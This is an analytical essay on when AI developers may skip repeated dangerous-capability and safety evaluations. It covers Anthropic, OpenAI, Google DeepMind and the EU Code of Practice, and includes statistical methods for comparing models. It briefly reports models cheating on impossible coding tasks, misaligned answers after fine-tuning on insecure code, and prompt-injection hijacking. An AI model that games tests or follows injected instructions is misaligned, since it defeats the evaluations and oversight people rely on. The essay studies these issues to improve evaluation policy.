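Anthropic also found mistakes in the older models' system card while rerunning its evaluations. One was in a test of how often a model cheats on impossible coding tasks after being explicitly told not to. The earlier card gave Opus 4 a rate of 5%, and the corrected figure was 19%. If the company had relied on the published results instead of repeating the tests, it would have kept using the wrong number. This error probably had little bearing on catastrophic risk, but it is a good reason to rerun at least an inexpensive part of any evaluation that a waiver relies on.

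The decision looks sound overall. The automated results support the claim that the update was small, and a long human trial would probably have added little so soon after the last assessment. Anthropic had also placed both models under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards as a precaution. It therefore didn't need to show that Opus 4.1 was too weak to help a novice with a biological weapon, and could concentrate on the next higher threshold, substantial help to state weapons programmes.

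### Version 3 and the Risk Reports

By early 2026 this approach had become difficult to apply, because it depended on showing that models were clearly below a threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low, though the tests could not show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

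Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, put the main assessment on a regular schedule instead of tying it to each model release. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a new release doesn't trigger a new report. The report describes the capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk of every model the company has publicly deployed and of certain internal models.

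Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed.

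The new standard makes testing easier to skip. It has no numerical threshold, so nobody can use a fourfold rule to check a claim that a model falls below it. The extra duty is to publish an analysis, which might rely heavily on old results, whereas version 2 required a comprehensive set of tests. Any earlier public analysis can also serve as the baseline, including one in a system card. Anthropic can therefore reset the baseline after each modest improvement by publishing something about the risks.

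On the other hand, it became harder to leave a model out altogether. Under version 2, a small update needed no further attention until the next trigger. Now every publicly deployed model must appear in a Risk Report, with evaluations and their results. Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. The rule for internal models also covers risks that arise before release, which matters if a company uses its best models for its own research.

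Developers can cover a group of models briefly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes nearly 60 pages to misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the section "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2" takes up about one of them. One page may be enough if the other models are weaker and no worse behaved. But it should explain why the long argument about the strongest models also covers the rest, since weaker models might have been trained differently or reached different users.

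### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

All three companies first used numerical thresholds to decide when to evaluate a model. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The range from twofold to sixfold suggests that nobody had a well-grounded way to choose the compute threshold.

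They then replaced those numbers with judgements. OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. Examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any smaller or updated model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. A developer following this rule can avoid a new assessment by arguing either that the model has no plausible chance of reaching the threshold or that existing safeguards cover the danger.

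Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions need another if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Whether a model needs an assessment therefore depends mostly on what counts as a version of an existing model and what counts as material.

The three rules require different comparisons. Anthropic must compare a new model with the strongest one it has publicly analysed, and Google DeepMind must compare it with an earlier version. OpenAI must compare it with a danger threshold and the safeguards for that threshold, so even a large improvement might need no new assessment if the model remains far from the threshold or the safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI's comparison is the most direct check of whether the model is safe enough, but it is also the hardest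 to make without tests.

Effective compute was a poor measure, and by 2026 a rule based on pretraining would have missed much of the progress that came from later training. But an outsider who knew the estimate could check whether a company had followed its rule, which is nearly impossible when the rule depends on a word like "significant" or "material".

### Claude Opus 4.8 and the model above it

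Anthropic applied the newer standard to Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026. The company compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it had not released for general use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that Opus 4.8 does not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Its capabilities in autonomous research fell between those of its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and those of Mythos Preview, and it was substantially behind Mythos Preview in cybersecurity. Because of this conclusion, Anthropic's policy did not require a separate risk analysis, but the company included one in the card.

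Anthropic also tested the model extensively. The card covers automated biology evaluations, hacking benchmarks, AI research, resistance to misuse and an extensive alignment assessment, with contributions from the outside groups AISI and Andon Labs. Anthropic used the comparison with Mythos Preview mainly to limit the argument it had to make about catastrophic risk, and less to limit testing.

Mythos Preview was available only to a restricted group, whereas anyone could use Opus 4.8, so the weaker model could be used in places where the stronger one had never been. Anthropic's card therefore examines two further routes to harm, in which the model undermines research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. Comparing capability scores would not have revealed these routes, because they depend on who uses the model.

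The second gap was that Anthropic had changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons two days before the release. Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new wording, it must be able to substitute for scarce world-leading experts, but the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic regards the change as a clarification and believes its earlier arguments would still work. They may well, since substituting for a leading expert is a demanding standard. But because the required level of damage is now lower, a model that fell below the old threshold doesn't necessarily fall below the new one. Anyone relying on an earlier result should check whether the definition has changed since.

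As with Opus 4.1, the behaviour tests turned up results that nobody could have predicted from the ranking. Opus 4.8 was more honest about flawed code than any previous Claude model. It was also somewhat easier than Opus 4.7 to hijack with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Anthropic's additional safeguards closed that gap in practice, but the company would not have known about it if it had assumed that a better model was better at everything.

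### Smaller models, siblings and a missing system card

Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026, is a more ordinary case. Anthropic considers it less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most of its tests, and had already published a system card for Opus 5.5. Under version 3.4, a model less capable than one whose risks are already public doesn't require a separate analysis, though the next Risk Report has to cover it. A reviewer would still want to see the tests on which Sonnet 5.5 isn't less capable, because its lower overall rank offers little reassurance if one of them bears on biological or cyber risk.

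Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, which is about as strong as a design argument for skipping repeated capability tests can get. Evaluators who test the model without safeguards under both names are testing the same weights twice, and they learn nothing from the second test. The argument doesn't extend to tests of the safeguards. If Fable's safeguards stop a certain attack, that is evidence about Mythos only if Mythos has the same protection against it.

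Google DeepMind relied on tests of larger Gemini models to evaluate its smaller Flash models. Its reason was at first that Flash was weaker, and later that, by the company's own assessment, Flash had made no material gain in the relevant domains. Both reasons fit the company's framework, which uses new capabilities and performance as criteria and doesn't exempt models for being small.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is the most disputed of these cases. The company released it to developers in April 2025 without a system card, the document in which it usually describes its safety testing. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT the following month, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave a fuller reason, saying that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was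 no more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already released.

GPT-4.1's ranking below o3 is a reasonable argument for testing it less for dangerous capabilities. If o3 had been fully evaluated and GPT-4.1 was weaker across the board, repeating the most expensive tests would probably have added little. The argument is much less convincing for tests of behaviour. Later in April, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, gave misaligned answers at a substantially higher rate than the older GPT-4o. GPT-4.1's ranking below o3 gave no indication of this. The experiment involved deliberate further training, so it doesn't show that the released model was dangerous in ordinary use.

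Because OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, outsiders also couldn't tell whether it had skipped a test or just not published the results. It may have tested the model thoroughly. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic published the rule, explained why it thought the model fell below its threshold, and listed the tests it ran and many that it didn't, so readers can dispute specific parts of its reasoning.

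### Who should judge the exemption

In all of these cases the developer decided whether its own model was exempt. Critics object that a developer saves time and money if it finds that its model is not much more capable, and that it usually holds most of the evidence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, similarly objects that the safety roadmap and Risk Reports under Anthropic's new policy still rely largely on self-reporting.

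A dispute in late 2026 shows how much can depend on this judgement. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The company considers it crossed if it observes or expects progress at double the usual rate and automation could plausibly be a substantial cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

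In its August Risk Report, Anthropic assessed the catastrophic risk from automated research as low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined that part of the report with access to a private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR staff member Ajeya Cotra wrote that it looked to her as though the company had already crossed it. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

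Days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company wrote in a stock-market filing of 10 November that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

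This shows the risk of deciding waivers one release at a time. A developer can correctly find that each new model adds little to the last and still, after enough releases, reach a level it meant to watch for. METR's doubts are about the July models, so they don't undermine the earlier decision on Opus 4.8. But they show that informed people with good access to the evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. When they do, showing that the next model is "no worse" doesn't settle whether that model has crossed it.

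If Anthropic decides that no model has crossed the automated-research threshold, it is also not required to get a full external review of that decision. Version 3.4 of its policy requires such a review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out information important for judging the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions are met. It has let METR conduct a review anyway, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request one. The policy also provides for a third party to check compliance about once a year, but that check covers procedure and not whether the company's conclusions were right.

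Developers reply that they should focus their effort on the most capable models. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic argued for concentrating the most stringent safeguards on the models that pose the greater risk and allowing more flexibility for the others. The same argument applies to testing, because expert red-teamers are scarce and testing a minor update leaves them less time for a model that might be dangerous. The three-month interval had already shown the problems with testing on a tight schedule.

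This is a good argument for testing some models less, but a weaker one for letting the developer alone decide which ones, because that decision depends on knowing where the frontier is, which was the point in dispute over automated research. An outside reviewer could examine the comparison behind an exemption and a small set of rerun tests without repeating the whole evaluation. The developer would have to share results it might prefer to keep private, such as those for unreleased models, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the reviewer's time.

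Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved towards the critics on this point. On 30 November 2026 he proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Regulators could block a model's release or even its internal use, and evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. A developer could still argue that a new model needs less testing, but it would have to persuade someone outside the company, as it already must under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act.

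## Arguing from similarity to a model already evaluated

Most of the waivers described so far relied on the claim that the new model is no riskier than one that evaluators have already tested. Developers have often made that case in a sentence or two. Appendix 2 of the EU's Code of Practice breaks it into six conditions, three for the older model and three for the new one. If the two models meet all six, a signatory may call the new one "similarly safe or safer" and skip outside evaluation and some reporting. The conditions are also useful to developers that haven't signed the Code, because a careful reviewer would raise much the same points about any comparison.

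### The older model

Samwald and colleagues call the older model a "safe reference model". To qualify a model, the company must normally have completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the model's risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office. A model also qualifies if it was on the market before the drafters published the safety chapter in July 2025, whether or not anyone had assessed it in this way.

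The company must also know enough about the reference model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. Under the Code, a company is assumed to know enough about any model it developed itself. For another developer's model, this assumption applies only if the company has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. Paid access through an interface doesn't provide that information, and downloadable weights probably don't either if the developer kept the training details secret.

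Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable, such as a serious incident or a new test method that reveals a capability the original testers missed.

A reference model is "safe" if its risks are acceptable, even if it isn't harmless. A model that could help a hacker may have acceptable risks because the company filters its answers and checks who its customers are. If a new model has the same scores but no filter, the comparison doesn't show that its risks are acceptable.

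The Code usually treats all versions of a model together, including those with different tools or safeguards, but for these comparisons it treats each version separately. A company that offers its new model both with and without a tool for running code therefore needs to make two comparisons. The test settings for the old and new models should also match, since giving tools only to the old model would make the new one look weaker than it is.

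### The new model

The company first identifies the new model's risks, as it would for any other model. It can argue from similarity only if it does not reasonably foresee any risk scenario that is materially different from those for the reference model. A risk scenario describes how harm could come about. For example, if the reference model handles only text and the new one also accepts photographs, a novice could photograph a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. That may be a new route to harm even if the new model does no better on written biology questions.

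The company then compares the two models' scores on relevant, up-to-date and light-weight benchmarks. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a "negligible" margin of error. The company may disregard small gains in capability that add no material risk.

"Light-weight" refers only to the size of the benchmark. Samwald and colleagues still require the company to run these benchmarks under the same measure as its other model evaluations, which calls for qualified staff, reproducible methods and a serious effort at elicitation. The lighter-touch evaluations that signatories run between full assessments don't have to meet those standards, so a company can't simply copy their scores into the comparison.

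Last, the two models must have no known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. The company has to consider architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. Elsewhere the Code lists sources of risk that benchmark scores don't reflect, such as how the company distributes the model, how many people use it, how fast it runs and how easily an attacker could remove its guardrails. If a company publishes the weights of a model that it previously offered only through its own servers, the model's scores stay the same, but anyone can now retrain it to stop refusing. A wider release also counts as a difference, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8.

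The word "known" weakens this condition, because a company that has not looked for differences will not know of any. The Code also rules out the status if there are other reasonable grounds to suspect a higher risk, which helps a little. A reviewer should still ask for a list of what the company checked, as well as what it found.

The company must leave a safety margin wide enough for measurement error and missing information when it judges the scores, the differences and its own knowledge of the reference model. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the status harder to justify.

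### One risk at a time

The company must apply these conditions separately to each systemic risk. Every signatory must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or of important decision-makers.

The appendix does not require the company to use the same reference model for every risk. The company could compare its new model with one older model on biology and with another on hacking. That is reasonable if each comparison is sound, but the new model may then combine abilities that no earlier model had together. A model that equals one predecessor in biology and another in operating software without supervision might be able to plan an experiment and run the automated equipment for it. The company should catch this when it writes its risk scenarios, if it writes them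 for the whole model rather than for one subject at a time.

### From "safely derived" to "similarly safe"

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) proposed an earlier, narrower version of this rule. Its measure on "safely derived models" covered models that a developer had made directly from a "safe originator model", for example by fine-tuning, distilling or quantizing it (storing its weights with less numerical precision to make it cheaper to run).

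| | March 2025 draft | Final Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relation between the models | The developer derived one directly from the other | No family relation needed |
| History of the older model | It went through the Code's risk process and met the acceptance criteria | The same, or it was on the market before the safety chapter came out |
| Benchmarks | General capabilities | Light-weight benchmarks relevant to the risk |
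| Changes that rule out the status | Any intended or foreseeable gain in general capability, and any change to risk-relevant capabilities, affordances or propensities | Known differences that could foreseeably add material risk |
| Scope | The model's whole risk profile | One risk at a time |

The drafters said they wanted to avoid needless repetition across versions of a model, but feared that too broad a definition of "similar models" would open a large loophole. They asked for critical comments. In *EU AI Act*, its response to the draft, Hugging Face welcomed the measure because it avoided duplicated effort.

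The final definition is broader in most respects. It no longer requires a family relation between the models, which is a limited loss because descent is weak evidence of equal capability. The draft, for example, treated a distilled model as derived even though distillation can involve a separate training run. But descent makes it easier to list the differences between two models. A developer that has only fine-tuned a model on a known set of examples can describe everything it changed, while two models with separate training runs may differ in ways that nobody has thought to check. A developer that can show direct descent should therefore still include it in the argument, although the Code no longer asks for it.

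General benchmarks can miss changes that benchmarks for a specific risk would show. For example, a model can become much better at finding software flaws without gaining any general knowledge. But a broad rise in ability, which general benchmarks do measure, is a warning sign for every risk, including those with no good specific benchmark. General benchmarks are also cheap to run, so it makes sense to report both kinds.

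In one way, the March draft gave developers more room to skip their own tests than the final text does. It expected signatories to make their best efforts to reuse earlier analysis, for example by using the originator's evaluation results instead of running the same evaluations again. The final appendix omits that example. In a separate part of the draft, Oliver and colleagues let developers do without external assessors if they could deem a model "sufficiently safe". The final Code ties that exemption to similarly safe status. The March wording, which a developer might cite to justify skipping internal tests, never took effect.

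### How a developer would write it up

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that a company can adapt for its own safety policy. METR based it mainly on the Code but warns that it may not follow the Code in every respect. The part on similar models sets out criteria for the reference model and the new one, then lists what the company may simplify. The company will still fully assess any risk for which the new model doesn't qualify, watch for unexpected capabilities or behaviour, and revise its decision if new information emerges.

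A company could adopt most of this wording as it stands, but three passages need attention.

The template rules out a reference model if monitoring after release or incident reports suggest unacceptable risk. The Code rules one out on any reasonable grounds for believing the risk is unacceptable, which would include a new test result from the company's own laboratory. A company that copied the template word for word might overlook such evidence against the reference model.

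For models that qualify, METR also lets the company run "lighter-touch evaluations" to confirm that the model stays within established bounds. A reader could think these lighter evaluations replace the company's own full evaluations, which the Code does not expressly allow. The policy should say which internal tests the company will cut and which provision permits the cuts.

In the third passage, the template applies the safety margins that the company already uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Those margins allow for things like later improvements to the model and failures of its safeguards. A comparison also needs an allowance for the error in both sets of test scores, and the company has to work that out separately.

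A policy explains only how the company will decide. To justify a particular model's status in its report to the AI Office, the company would need to identify, for each risk, the reference model and its last full assessment. It would also need to describe the scenarios it considered, give the benchmark results with the number of questions and the test settings, and list every known difference between the models with a reason why it doesn't matter.

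The benchmark condition will be harder to meet for some risks than for others. METR lists example evaluations for each of the four risks, and those for hacking and biology include ready-made question sets and tasks. For harmful manipulation, it lists only two persuasion studies, both of which measured effects on human readers. A company can't repeat such a study in an afternoon, so it may have no suitable light-weight benchmark for manipulation. It should then admit that it can't show the benchmark condition has been met, instead of substituting a loosely related test.

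The template also contains a similarity argument in the opposite direction. It notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took precautions because their models might have reached a threshold for biological risk. It then presumes that any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks has reached that threshold too, unless later evidence points the other way. Similar scores are a good enough reason to add safeguards, because unnecessary safeguards do limited harm, but using the same evidence to remove a check could have much worse results.

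### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a reference model and a new model each answer 400 questions on a benchmark, and the reference model gets 62% right and the new model 60%. A different set of 400 questions would have given slightly different scores, so the new model could be stronger than the reference model despite its lower score, and the company needs to know by how much.

Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two scores as fractions and *n* for the number of questions each model answered. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is

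√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

With these figures, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the observed difference plus 1.645 times the standard error, which is −2 + 5.7, or about +3.7 points. A bound calculated this way is too low about one time in twenty. The test result is therefore compatible with a new model that is weaker, equal or up to about 3.7 points stronger.

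More questions reduce the uncertainty, but slowly:

| Questions per model | Upper bound on the new model's advantage, in points |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | +9.3 |
| 400 | +3.7 |
| 800 | +2.0 |
| 1,600 | +0.8 |
| 3,200 | 0.0 |

If the observed scores stayed the same, the company would need about 3,200 questions to conclude that the new model is no stronger at all. Few dangerous-capability tests are close to that size. When Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4 on 35 hacking challenges, Opus 4.1 solved 18 and Opus 4 solved 16. By the same calculation, Opus 4.1's true advantage could have been as large as 25 percentage points. Anthropic had other evidence that the update was small, but those 35 challenges could not have established it.

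The company can narrow the range more easily if both models answer the same questions. It can then look only at the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't show which model is better. Suppose that, out of 400 shared questions, only the reference model gets 44 right and only the new model gets 36 right. The scores are still 62% and 60%, but the upper bound falls from +3.7 points to about +1.7. The range narrows more when the models agree more often, as they are likely to when one is an update of the other. The calculation requires the old model's answers to each question, so the company should keep them after the first evaluation.

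Running the same questions several times helps less. It averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but doesn't show how the model would do on questions the benchmark leaves out.

### Why "no higher" needs a stated tolerance

Taken literally, the benchmark condition can reject a model that is exactly as capable as its reference. Chance decides which of two equally capable models scores higher on a benchmark, so the new model has roughly an even chance of scoring no higher. With ten independent benchmarks, its chance of scoring no higher on any of them is about ½¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024 (ties make it slightly higher), so almost every harmless update would fail.

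The same model is much more likely to pass when there are fewer benchmarks. With three, it passes about one time in eight. A company that wanted the status would therefore have a reason to run as few tests as possible, so the strict rule would reduce the amount of evidence.

The literal rule is also too lenient towards a stronger model when applied to a single short benchmark. On 400 questions, a new model with a true score of 65% will score no higher than a reference model with a true score of 62% about one time in five.

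The Code's allowance for a "negligible margin of error" doesn't solve this by itself, and one reading of it makes matters worse. A company might claim that a higher score is within the margin whenever the difference isn't statistically significant. With 100 questions per model, a new model scoring 72% against the earlier model's 62% would pass, because the difference isn't significant at the usual one-sided 5% level. With fewer questions, even larger gains would pass. This reading can't be right, because the Code also calls for a safety margin to cover measurement error, and lists sample size and statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real difference) among the signs of a sound evaluation.

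A better method is to choose a tolerance before the test, such as 3 or 5 points, and accept the new model only if the upper bound on its advantage over the old one falls below that tolerance. Medical researchers use the same approach, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The company then has to show that the models are similar enough, which is harder with a small or noisy test. The Code leaves room for a tolerance because it lets companies disregard minor gains that add no material risk, but it gives no figure.

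This method needs larger tests than most developers are used to. Suppose two equally capable models each score about 60% and the tolerance is 5 points. If each model answers a different set of 400 questions, the new model would pass only 42% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need about 1,650 questions, or about 700 if both models answer the same questions and disagree on a fifth of them. To pass all ten benchmarks together 90% of the time, each model would need about 3,000 separate questions per benchmark. A company could reasonably choose a few benchmarks closely related to the risk and make them larger.

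An entry in the company's report might then state that both models answered the same 800 cyber questions, with the old model scoring 62% and the new one 60%. It might add that the models disagreed on a fifth of the questions, and that the upper bound on the new model's advantage was 0.6 points, below the tolerance of 3 points set beforehand. A reader could check every step of this comparison, but not a statement that the models "performed similarly".

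The company still has to explain why 3 points would not matter. A gain of 3 points on easy questions may be trivial, while the same gain on the hardest tasks might mean the model can complete an attack it previously could not. METR warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly to the capacity for real harm. People who understand the threat therefore have to choose the tolerance, though statistics can show that a gain is smaller than it.

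### Old models that nobody fully assessed

A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. Without an exception like this, there would have been nothing to compare new models with when the Code came out, because no model had completed its process. The risk is limited because models from mid-2025 are now well behind the best. A new model that really is no stronger than one of them adds little to what attackers could already use.

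But an old model may still be harmful. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, early enough to qualify as a reference by date, but with precautionary safeguards against biological misuse. A company that used such a model as its reference for biological risk would have to match both its evaluation scores and its safeguards.

Other old models may have had very little testing. The remaining conditions protect only partly against this, since a company can be familiar with its model's design and have no reports of trouble while knowing little about what the model can do when experts use it. This gap in knowledge could last until at least August 2027, the deadline for older models to comply with the Act.

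A reviewer should therefore treat the date as permission to use the old model in a comparison, not as evidence that it is safe. The company should provide its records of whatever tests it ran at the time and rerun the comparison benchmarks on both models with current elicitation methods. If those records contain little evidence about a serious risk, the company should fully evaluate the old model for that risk. It can then use the results for every later model it compares with the old one, so the work per waiver may be small.

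### Drift along a chain of comparisons

Suppose a company tolerates a gain of up to 3 points, and each of its next five releases is 2 points stronger than the one before. If the company compares each release only with its predecessor and tests accurately enough, all five pass, even though the fifth is 10 points stronger than the last fully evaluated model.

Measurement errors build up too. If the company uses a fresh set of 400 questions for each of the five comparisons and adds up the results, it must allow about 12.7 points for chance at the 95% level. For one direct comparison between the fifth release and the original model, it must allow 5.7 points. The direct comparison is more accurate and requires one pair of tests instead of five.

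The Code's wording leaves some doubt about whether such chains are allowed. A model released since July 2025 can be a reference only if it has completed the full assessment, but a model with similarly safe status may have skipped parts of it. On a strict reading, a model that skipped parts can't be a reference for the next one. A company could reply that the model completed everything the Code required of it. The strict reading fits the rule's purpose better, because it stops a company from basing a long series of exemptions on a single evaluation.

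Whichever reading is correct, developers can fix the problem by comparing every new model directly with the last one that had a full evaluation, as Anthropic did under version 2 of its policy. The tolerance then applies to the total gain since that evaluation. In the example above, the second release would already need a new full evaluation. Developers also need to keep a running list of small differences in safeguards or affordances, because five minor additions to a model's tools may together let it do something that none of them would alone.

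### Small models that are strong in one subject

Developers often distil a smaller model from a larger one. The smaller model may be weaker on most tests but stronger in a subject the developer emphasised. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, beat a larger model on command-line work, which also matters in hacking.

The Code deals with part of this problem by requiring that all the relevant scores be no higher than the reference model's, so a company can't offset a gain in hacking with a loss in chemistry. But a single score can hide the same kind of trade. In a cyber benchmark, half the tasks might involve finding flaws in software and half writing code to exploit them. The reference model solves 50% of each half. The new model solves 30% of the first half and 66% of the second, so its overall score is 48% and it appears weaker. If attackers can already find flaws with other tools and struggle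 mainly to exploit them, the new model is more dangerous.

To guard against this, the company should report separate scores for the skills an attacker lacks and would need to cause serious harm. It should choose those skills before testing and include enough questions on each. Splitting a 400-question benchmark into ten parts afterwards would leave 40 questions in each, too few to show much.

Price and speed matter as well. Suppose that a small model costs a tenth as much to run as the reference model and solves a given hacking task on 20% of attempts, while the reference model solves it on 40%. An attacker can make ten attempts with the small model for the price of one with the reference model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. Repeated attempts often fail for the same reason, so the real figure would be lower. The calculation also applies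 only where the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked. Still, a company that compares a cheap model with an expensive one should test them at equal cost as well as with an equal number of attempts.

### What light benchmarks miss

Two models can score the same on a quick test and differently on a longer one. One reason is that both may already be close to the maximum score on the quick test. If the reference model answers 97% of a set of biology questions correctly, a much stronger model can improve by at most 3 points, so it would pass a similarity check with a 5-point tolerance regardless of what it could do in a laboratory. Anthropic had this problem with its quick biology tests by early 2026. A company should choose benchmarks on which the reference model still fails a good share of the tasks, and replace them when the model no longer fails enough of them.

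Short test runs can also hide a difference between models. AISI found that models solved some hacking tasks only with very large token budgets, so a new model that makes better use of a long run might score no higher than its predecessor on a short one. Supporting software can have a similar effect. If engineers spent months adapting tools to the old model and then use them unchanged with the new one, the new model may do worse than it would with tools adapted to it. The company should give each model the setup that suits it best, and run at least a sample of tasks at the largest budget that a serious attacker could afford.

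A more basic problem is that the light test may measure the wrong thing. Multiple-choice questions about viruses test knowledge, whereas a full evaluation might measure how much the model helps a novice carry out the work. If the company has already run both tests on pairs of models, it can check whether the same model in each pair came out stronger on both.

Most developers will have few such pairs. If the light benchmark gave the right order in six out of six cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 39%, using the same 95% standard. That record gives some support for screening models with the benchmark, but not for relying on it alone for the most serious risks. For those risks, the developer should repeat at least one demanding test from the original evaluation, choosing the one most likely to show a difference. If the new model does clearly better on it, the developer should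 drop the similarity argument for that risk and run the full evaluation.

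## Arguing that a model lacks what a dangerous capability needs

A similarity argument needs an older model that someone has already tested. If a developer has no such model, or its new model is more capable than the tested one, it can try to argue inability instead. An inability argument is that the model can't do something dangerous because it lacks something the task requires. For instance, a weather model can't write malware because it produces only forecasts.

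An argument like this supports a waiver only if it passes two checks:

1. The dangerous capability requires what is missing.
2. What is missing stays missing through the change that made the new test fall due.

The weather model passes both checks, because malware consists of code and the model still can't produce code after its developer retrains it on another year of observations. A chatbot that can't break into a network because it has no internet connection may pass the first check. But it fails the second if the test is due because the company is adding a web browser.

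The first check rules out more arguments than one might expect, because a feature can be common among weak models without causing their weakness. Small models tend to be bad at hacking, but no hacking task requires a particular number of parameters. A developer that cites its model's small size is relying on a correlation that may not hold when training improves.

Developers will rarely be certain on either point. Let *a* be the chance that the missing thing has come back since the last evaluation, and *b* the chance that the model has the capability even though the thing is still missing. Then *p*, the chance that the model is dangerous, is at most *a* + *b*. A developer that is 99% sure on each point can only claim that *p* is below about 2%. In the earlier example of a $1 million test, *p* had to be below 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%, so 2% is a hundred times too high. So most inability arguments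 justify dropping an expensive test only if the developer keeps a cheap one.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers whose models trail the best ones, sets a similar standard for ruling out a capability with tests. The developer finds a task that any model with the capability could do, then shows that its own model can't do it, even after a serious effort that includes fine-tuning, supporting software and tools. An inability argument relies on a missing ingredient instead of a failed task, and it should still hold after the same effort.

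### Too little scale or general ability

The simplest inability argument is that a model is too weak to be dangerous in any field. METR's draft accepts this while three conditions hold:

- On general benchmarks, the model scores below limits that place it behind the best models of, for example, early 2024.
- On cheap benchmarks related to weapons, hacking and AI research, it scores well below both those models and human experts.
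- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences.

A developer whose model meets all three conditions has to run only the cheap benchmarks, during development and before release, and can skip costlier tests such as trials with human novices. Once a model fails any condition, the developer has to run the full set of tests, then repeat it after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months.

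METR leaves the score limits blank and lists the results of well-known models and human experts as a guide. On multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, human experts score 79% and GPT-4o scores 57.4%. Developers should choose the limits with care, because some of the listed models are too recent to base them on. For the same questions, METR lists a score of 73.1% for o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, so a limit just below that score would let through models well ahead of those from early 2024.

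The draft has good reason to require low scores on every benchmark, because a single hazard benchmark can evidently rank two models in the wrong order. On one test of finding security flaws in code, Claude 3 Opus scored 14.1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer model that was stronger on most tests, scored 13.1%. The third condition covers a case that general benchmarks would miss entirely, since a model trained mainly on DNA may fail every test in English and still be good at designing genes.

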